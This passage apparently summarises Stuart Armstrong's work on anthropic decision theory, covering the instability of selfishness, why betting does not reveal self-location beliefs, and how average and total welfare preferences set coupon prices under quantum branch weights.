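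In a footnote, Armstrong concludes that selfishness is "not a stable concept", because agents that can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so. Wei Dai reached a similar conclusion about percept agents and changing agents. Armstrong also thinks philosophers should start from an agent's preferences and work out which concept of identity fits those preferences, which may differ between agents, instead of trying to deduce what people ought to want from a theory of personal identity.

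Betting behaviour alone therefore can't show what an agent believes about its location. *Against Self-Location* makes the same point with copies that care more about the winnings of heavier successors. They bet as if they thought they were more likely to be one of the heavier ones, even if they don't believe this. *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018) suggests that experience could still guide such an agent. The agent in that paper values its descendants half by the halfers' rule and half by the thirders'. If its memories fit the thirders' rule better, its next decision will mostly affect descendants to whom that rule gives more weight, so it acts as though it had found evidence for the thirders.

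Armstrong's method also shows how copies within a branch combine with branch weights. In a version that replaces the coin with the spin measurement, the machine creates one person if the result is up and two if it is down, and the coupon pays 1 for down. Someone who cares about average welfare within each branch will pay up to 2/3, which is the weight of down. Someone who cares about total welfare will pay up to 4/5, because there are two buyers in the down-branch. Both use the Born weights, and they would pay the same price if each branch contained only one person.
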